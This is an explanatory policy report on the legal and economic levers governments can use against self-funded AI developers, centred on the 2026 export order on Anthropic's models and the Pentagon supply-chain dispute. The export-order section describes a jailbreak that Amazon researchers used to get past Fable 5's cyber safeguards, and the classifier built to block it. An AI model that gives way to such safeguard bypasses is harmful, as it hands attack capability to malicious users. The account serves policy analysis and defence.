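# Legal and economic levers governments could use to impose safety requirements on self-funded AI developers

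## What a government can demand of a developer it does not fund

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google, all of them American. Meta and xAI compete with them, as do Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI. Governments have often set safety rules for scientists by attaching conditions to research grants, but these companies fund their models with money from investors and customers, and a company that needs no grant can decline the conditions along with the money. The government then has to use other levers, meaning legal or economic powers that can make a developer do what it otherwise would not. These include export licences, purchasing conditions, emergency production laws, fines, lawsuits, and control over the chips and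 electricity that AI needs. People disagree about whether each lever could compel a developer to adopt safety practices, and whether it would drive the developer to another country.

### How the developers pay for their work

Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because the company went public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised in June. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

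Anthropic's customers now bring in about as much in a year as its share sale raised in total. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) also reports a profit "on an adjusted basis" for that quarter. Two weeks later, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reported growing losses. Both can be right, since an adjusted figure leaves out some costs. Run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company has promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and it expects about half of that to fall due by the end of 2030. That half comes to more than $100 billion a year, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for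 the computing it has already ordered.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cited Wall Street Journal and Financial Times reporting that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, flat for two months, and that it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter and trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, covered the same slowdown. Google and Meta, by contrast, can pay for their models out of their advertising businesses.

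Investors can fund a developer without controlling it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges its directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. A company that the co-founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. A government would therefore have little influence over Anthropic's safety decisions through its ordinary shareholders, and would have more through the company's need for uninterrupted sales.

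### The laboratories that grant rules missed

US policy on dangerous pathogens is a close precedent. Some laboratories do gain-of-function research, which alters viruses or bacteria in ways that could make them more harmful or contagious, usually to predict outbreaks or design vaccines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governed laboratory safety. The partial exception was the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer listed organisms and toxins. Outside that program, federal policy generally did not cover privately funded research.

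President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, signed on May 5, 2025, was partly meant to close this gap. It gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money, and to draft a legislative proposal wherever the government lacked the necessary powers. The order's penalties, however, applied only to federal contracts and grants. A violator could lose its current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

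In the main policy, published on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after its deadline, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and required independent review of borderline projects. An institution that takes federal life-sciences money must also report any such work it does with private money every year. A laboratory with no federal money is only strongly encouraged to follow equivalent procedures, and warned that failing to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal funds or contracts. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such work by US entities would take further legislation. Fourteen months after the order, rules for privately funded research were still left for a working group to explore.

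Scientists also objected to what the rules forbid. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued for investing in safe facilities and training rather than banning research that helps detect and treat disease. That objection would be even stronger against a statute that covered everyone.

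The same thing happened with synthetic DNA, which a malicious buyer could use to build a pathogen. On November 5, 2026, fifteen months late, the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may end up screening all orders, but one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. Major US suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and bills are pending in both chambers of Congress. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, is also rewriting its biosafety guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment*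 (2026) would extend them from engineered genetic material to all biohazards, but it leaves open whether they would cover private laboratories.

Grant conditions can therefore reach private projects inside a funded university, and perhaps some private buyers of DNA. They have very little effect on organisations that never apply for grants, which is roughly the position of frontier developers. However, while a private pathogen laboratory can be small and obscure, a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales is easy to find and has a great deal to lose.

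### Safety practices and what outsiders can see

The US government has already required developers to report on several safety practices, meaning things they do to reduce serious harm. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes what President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, made developers report: their training of powerful models and the security around it; who held the model weights (the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working model) and how they protected them; and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The usefulness of such reports depends on how well the government can check them, which varies a lot from one practice to another.

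| Safety practice | What outsiders can observe | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | The plan and its promises | Whether staff follow it |
| Testing before release | How the released model behaves in outsiders' own tests | Whether the developer tested it earlier, what it found, and how models behave that it never releases |
| Securing model weights | Very little until a theft becomes public | Nearly everything |
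| Reporting incidents | Incidents that affect customers or third parties | Incidents that stay inside the company |
| Admitting outside inspectors | Whether inspectors are at work and what they publish | Whether the company shows them all they need |
| Limiting the size of training runs | Rough signs, such as chip purchases and electricity use | What the computers are running |

Some of the most important safety practices are among the hardest for outsiders to see. Unless a government can send inspectors or demand records, it has to rely on the developer or whistleblowers to tell it whether the developer is meeting a duty to secure its model weights.

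### Four kinds of lever

Levers differ in what happens to a developer that refuses. A command is a government order to do something or to stop, and refusing it is unlawful. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, includes such powers, and the Biden administration relied on it for the reporting duties above. Where permission is required, the activity is unlawful until the government agrees to it. Export licences are the main example, and this category also includes the US government's June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and reviews of foreign investment.

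Governments can attach safety conditions to benefits such as grants, contracts, subsidies and protection from antitrust suits. A developer can turn down the benefit to avoid the conditions, so the strength of this lever depends on how much the developer wants the benefit. A company that is struggling to raise $20 billion may want a subsidy more than one that has just raised $81 billion. The remaining kind of lever changes the developer's costs. Fines, damages, taxes and insurance premiums leave a developer free to carry on as before if it pays them.

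If the worst penalty for breaking a law is a fine that the company can easily afford, the law works as a price, even if it is written as a command. It works as a command if a court can order the company to stop and hold executives who disobey in contempt.

Bullock and colleagues surveyed existing US powers in July 2024, deliberately including some far-fetched ones. They judged the government reasonably likely to use the Defense Production Act's powers to prioritise contracts, likely to make further use of export controls, and unlikely to use an emergency power under the Communications Act of 1934 to seize or shut down electronic devices. Their short answer to whether existing law could support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models was "no".

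### When a threat is credible

A lever is credible if the government has the legal authority to use it, can detect non-compliance, can set a penalty that is large relative to the firm's revenue, and would impose that penalty even if doing so hurt its own interests.

A developer that cared only about money would comply when compliance cost less than the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government detects a breach and by the chance that it then imposes the fine and the courts uphold it. A fine of 1% of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate would be $810 million. If the government detected half of all breaches, and fines were imposed and upheld in 40% of those cases, the expected penalty would be $162 million, less than one day's sales. A safety practice that delayed a major product by a week could easily cost more. A flat fine of $1 million would equal between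 six and seven minutes of sales.

Companies also care about their reputation, their staff and the harm itself, so the formula understates compliance. But it shows why a bigger fine may achieve less than better inspection, since *F* hardly matters when *p* is close to zero. It also shows why an order to stop selling is much more severe than most fines. Such an order would cost Anthropic about $220 million a day, and the company would still have to pay for computing.

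A government has most reason to hesitate over the heaviest penalties. Stopping a leading developer's sales would hurt its customers, very likely including public agencies, and might give foreign rivals an advantage. Since November 2026, stopping Anthropic's sales would also hurt anyone who holds its shares. A government's willingness to act can also change with an election. Critics disputed whether the DPA allowed the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, but nobody had sued when Bullock and colleagues wrote. The duties ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

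### What it means for a developer to leave

Relocation means moving a headquarters, staff or computing capacity to another jurisdiction. A developer can move each separately, and each move escapes different laws. Anthropic, for example, has its legal seat in Delaware and its main offices in San Francisco. Moving the legal seat is largely paperwork, and on its own it would do little against extraterritorial rules, which apply wherever a company sells or operates. Moving staff takes longer because people have families and visas, and it may need a licence where the government controls the technical knowledge they hold. Computing capacity is the hardest to move because it consists of buildings, power connections and chips, and a developer with long leases keeps paying for them after it has left.

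Withdrawing from a market is different from relocating. A developer can stop offering a product in a country without moving anything, and may never have had an office there. It gives up the revenue but avoids duties that apply to sales there. The government loses some of its influence over the developer, while the models continue to improve elsewhere. People often confuse the two in public debate, treating a threat to withhold a product as a threat to relocate.

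Evidence on all this is uneven. Cases in which governments have used a lever on an AI developer are the most direct evidence, but they are few and recent, and a settlement can make it unclear which side gave way. An unused statute may grant authority on paper, but judges might not accept a novel use of it. Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate the odds of a successful legal challenge because too much would depend on the details. Telephone companies and nuclear plants have decades of experience with orders and inspectors, but they cannot move their networks and reactors abroad, so their compliance may overstate what a software company would accept. Economic models and relocation statistics describe how firms respond on average, usually to modest changes in costs, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. The developers' own warnings are weak evidence, since a company that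 dislikes a rule gains by threatening to leave whether or not it would go. Their conduct is better evidence, but only about rules as strict as those they have faced so far.

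## The 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and the release reviews that followed

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two of its newest models, and within hours Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

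### The voluntary scheme of June 2

The executive order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump declined to sign a first version, under which developers would have given the government access to such models for 90 days before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the only substantive change in the version he signed less than two weeks later was that the 90 days became 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits the shorter period to David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the president. Sacks also pushed for a clause against licensing.

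Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order still leaves room for an agency to license models, because section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports.

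The order contains no penalty for staying out of the scheme, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who stay out might find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a major developer might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme.

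### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

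Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing, then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to the Treasury secretary, and that a 24-hour scramble followed. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the models, without success.

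Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Such a letter notifies one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered people inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff.

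The letter did not bar American customers from using the models, but they lost access because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had to withdraw two products, but its older models stayed on sale and the rest of its business kept running.

Anthropic complied with the order and objected to it on the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that applying that standard across the industry would halt new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Its engineers met officials almost daily.

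A second letter on June 26 partly lifted the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but Commerce could name its users in advance, which it could not do for a public product like Fable 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

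### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's order was lawful only if Anthropic exports something when a server in the United States answers a foreigner's prompt. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so through the Export Administration Regulations.

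Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

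Both provisions apply only if there is an export or a transfer. An export ordinarily means sending something out of the country, but under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to Anthropic's customers, who send questions and receive answers but never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

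BIS had also taken this view of cloud computing in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as outside export control so long as nobody transferred technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that all three were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Supporters of a narrow reading cite the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power today, but it is at most suggestive, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law.

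The strength of the government's case depends on who is using the model and what they receive.

| Situation | What the person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office works directly with the weights | The model itself | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A Canadian student in Chicago asks Fable 5 to explain a poem | Text with no link to any controlled item | Probably not |
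| A customer in Toronto obtains working code for a cyberattack | Text that may itself be controlled technology | Possibly, for that answer |
| A customer in Toronto has an account but has not used it | Nothing yet | No, if potential access is not a release |

The attack-code example is the basis of the government's best argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that this definition arguably covers some of a model's answers, such as those that would help an adversary mount a cyberattack. Those answers would clearly count as released, because the user receives them. To justify a ban on all foreign access on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

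Even if the filters were poor, the letter would not fit this theory well. Lutnick placed the licence requirement on the models and did not identify any controlled item their answers would help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested closely resemble the "potential access" that BIS had already said was not a release.

Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling answers begins to resemble handing over the model. However, the regulations' treatment of ordinary software weakens this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code that programmers wrote from the object code that a computer runs, though the process is slow and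 difficult. The regulations still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export.

The worldwide scope of the order needs its own justification, because section 744.22 concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but said it was unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. Commerce could answer that the regulation covers diversion, and that someone in Moscow can easily use an account opened in Toronto. That is a reasonable argument for controlling accounts abroad, but a less persuasive one for restricting a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

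The order also drew a procedural objection. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. That does not answer the question about public notice.

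Another defence available to Anthropic was an exception for software that a company has already disseminated widely. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible, though it is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because Anthropic had given the public access to Fable 5 without ever giving out the software.

It is not clear that other statutes would have served the government better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but they rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars controls on "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well qualify. Commerce could have put model weights on its public list of controlled items, as the Biden administration had done in January 2025, but the Trump administration had abandoned that rule. The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest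 for ordinary customers. Rozenshtein warned that enforcing the order for those employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

No court has decided whether the order's contested reading of the law was correct. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order was in force for eighteen days, and the government lifted it before a judge could rule. A developer that received a similar letter would have to decide whether to comply long before a court could resolve the legal question.

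### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman on June 24 to make sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

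OpenAI agreed. The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was limiting access at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not specify any, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026).

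The order against Anthropic may have frightened OpenAI into agreeing, but the case is weaker evidence of coercion than the dates suggest. OpenAI certainly knew the consequences of Anthropic's refusal. But Axios's source also said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut its models off. OpenAI said a short preview was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, and it may have had that reason even without a threat.

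### The unpublished framework

The government finished its framework for voluntary reviews by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials presented the final version to companies at the White House but did not let anyone photograph or scan it, Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). They also told the companies that they would not publish it.

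Outsiders therefore rely mostly on accounts from people who were present or were briefed afterwards. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Companies may submit such models for review under agreed security terms. There is no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, an omission that stood out after a July breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

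Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes critics who think the exemption favours Chinese companies, since many of the best open models are Chinese. An American company that keeps its weights secure may face a review from which a Chinese company that releases its weights is exempt. A defender can fairly reply that a Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to have volunteered for review, and that the government can restrict the use of Chinese models in other ways. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

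Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that smaller companies feared that those left out of the briefings would not opt in because they knew too little about the process. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, said in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that such decisions belong in a civilian agency, where they can be "seen and questioned".

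The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers and who has access to it among the unanswered questions. Developers have kept releasing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which were reviewed, how long the reviews took or whether officials asked for changes. Most of what is known about how the government handles a release therefore comes from two cases in June and July.

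### Whether this is licensing

Conner also made the fullest case against the administration, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the steps together meant the government was deciding what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. Once one company has lost two products, every other company will take a request as a threat. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, made a similar complaint. He told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could prove more burdensome than anything under Biden.

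The administration denies that companies need its permission to release models. *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light". A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Sacks defended the action against Anthropic as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to fix or withdraw the model.

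Some independent commentators are also fairly charitable. Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a weapon aimed at Europe, whether it reflected a legitimate security concern or was misguided. Conner conceded that another administration might have done the same. The order was bound to raise suspicion of a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The request to OpenAI two weeks after the order counts somewhat against that suspicion, because it shows officials applying similar caution to a company they were not fighting.

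From June 12 to June 30, the law as Commerce read it forbade Anthropic to provide Fable 5 to foreigners without a licence, which is licensing in the plain sense of the word. OpenAI, by contrast, could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, though nobody knows whether Lutnick would have responded with another letter.

Kessler's testimony in July makes the White House's account hard to accept in full. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, and that developers who ignored the executive order's path knew this by now. A developer can still refuse a review, but it knows that the head of the export control bureau has raised the possibility of restricting its model instead. The arrangement has much of the force of a licensing system but lacks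 the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that usually come with one.

### Speed, proportion and safety changes

Only about a day passed between Amazon's warning and the shutdown, whereas rulemaking takes months or years. The episode also allows an unusually clean comparison between a request and an order. If the administration's account is right, Anthropic refused a request to pause its models and then, within about a day and on much the same evidence, obeyed an order to restrict them. Anthropic complied even though it thought the order was wrong.

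Moving abroad would not have helped Anthropic, because sending the weights to a data centre in another country would have been an export in the ordinary sense and would have needed a licence while the letter was in force. Customers can move more easily than weights, and the order gave businesses outside the United States a reason to avoid depending on a single American model. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US industry. A threat to keep a leading model offline for a year is therefore less credible than a threat to do so for two or three weeks.

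Whether the order was proportionate depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and most of the public evidence on that comes from Anthropic. When the company tested the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, and every other model in the test did too, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere.

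Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have known things it did not publish. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. Rasser argues that even if the government's technical case was sound, officials had no standard way to check Amazon's claim and no remedy between doing nothing and imposing emergency controls. A deadline for fixing the jailbreak, for example, would have disrupted users much less. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with such powers.

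The most specific safety change was a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests to Fable 5. Anthropic trained it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, which it blocks in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The classifier improves protection against one method of attack, but the improvement is small if weaker models could already do the same work.

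Anthropic's other promises may matter more. It promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this expanded on work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years, and it published no penalty for falling short. It also announced round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, though nothing public shows the government demanded this. OpenAI's "many changes" cannot be assessed because they are unspecified.

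These measures all concern hacking and the release of models to customers, which is roughly as far as an export control can go. BIS can restrict who receives a model, but it has much less control over how a developer trains one or how American staff use it internally. An export order is therefore a poor way to make a developer run a smaller training experiment or report an accident in its own laboratory. The order did affect the security of model weights by barring foreign employees from the models, but that ban lasted only two weeks, and neither side announced any lasting change to how Anthropic protects the weights.

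## Government purchasing and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Less than four months before the June export order, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain over a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions. The dispute is the fullest test so far of purchasing as a lever on a frontier developer, although the government was trying to loosen safeguards rather than tighten them.

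### How a buyer sets terms

The simplest method is to write a condition into the contract. A contract term usually covers only what the developer sells to the government, so the developer can comply by making a separate version for the government. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Claude Gov terms of use allowed some work that the ordinary terms restricted, including offensive cyber operations.

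Agencies can also demand a security review before they buy, which lets them examine a product closely even if they have no power to compel inspections. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In June 2025 Claude also received a high-level authorization under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before operational use.

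The harshest method is exclusion, which can reach well beyond the government's purchases. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorization act barred agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video equipment made by Huawei and four other Chinese companies. From August 2020 it also barred agencies from contracting with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial part of its systems, even if the company uses it only for work unrelated to the government. A company that sells boots to the army therefore has to check the security cameras in its warehouse. When federal purchasing officials wrote the rule, nearly 400,000 vendors were registered to sell to the government, and the officials expected compliance to cost more than $10 billion in the first year. Enforcement depends mainly on companies' own declarations, and a company that makes a false one risks a fraud suit.

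The Pentagon's experience with cybersecurity suggests that such declarations are unreliable. Since the end of 2017 it has required contractors that handle sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements, and for years it let them assess themselves. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors by Merrill Research, 87% scored below 70 on a scale where full compliance earns 110. A company that sells compliance services paid for the survey, so the figure may overstate the problem, but the Pentagon had already concluded that it needed outside checks. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification began appearing in new contracts in November 2025. The Pentagon estimated that the scheme would eventually cover about 221,000 companies and that about 77,000 of them would need a certificate from an outside assessor.

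### The "any lawful use" dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

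In a January 9 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. That designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets agencies exclude the supplier's products. He also raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

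Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Formal determinations followed on March 3 under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute.

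The Pentagon's best argument is that an unelected company should not decide how the military fights, since courts, Congress and elected officials oversee the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a vendor whose product is essential to a mission creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic could reply that it claimed no control over operations. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a seller is normally free to decide what it sells.

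OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon complicates the Pentagon's case. OpenAI announced it on the day of the designation, and Sam Altman said that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, point out that OpenAI had built its protections into its technical systems and arranged for its staff to work alongside officials, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions in the contract. They ask whether the Pentagon objected to the safeguards or to a vendor's independent control over them. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon conceded much less to OpenAI than Altman's announcement implied.

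### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 law that lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. The other designation was made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction over cases under that section.

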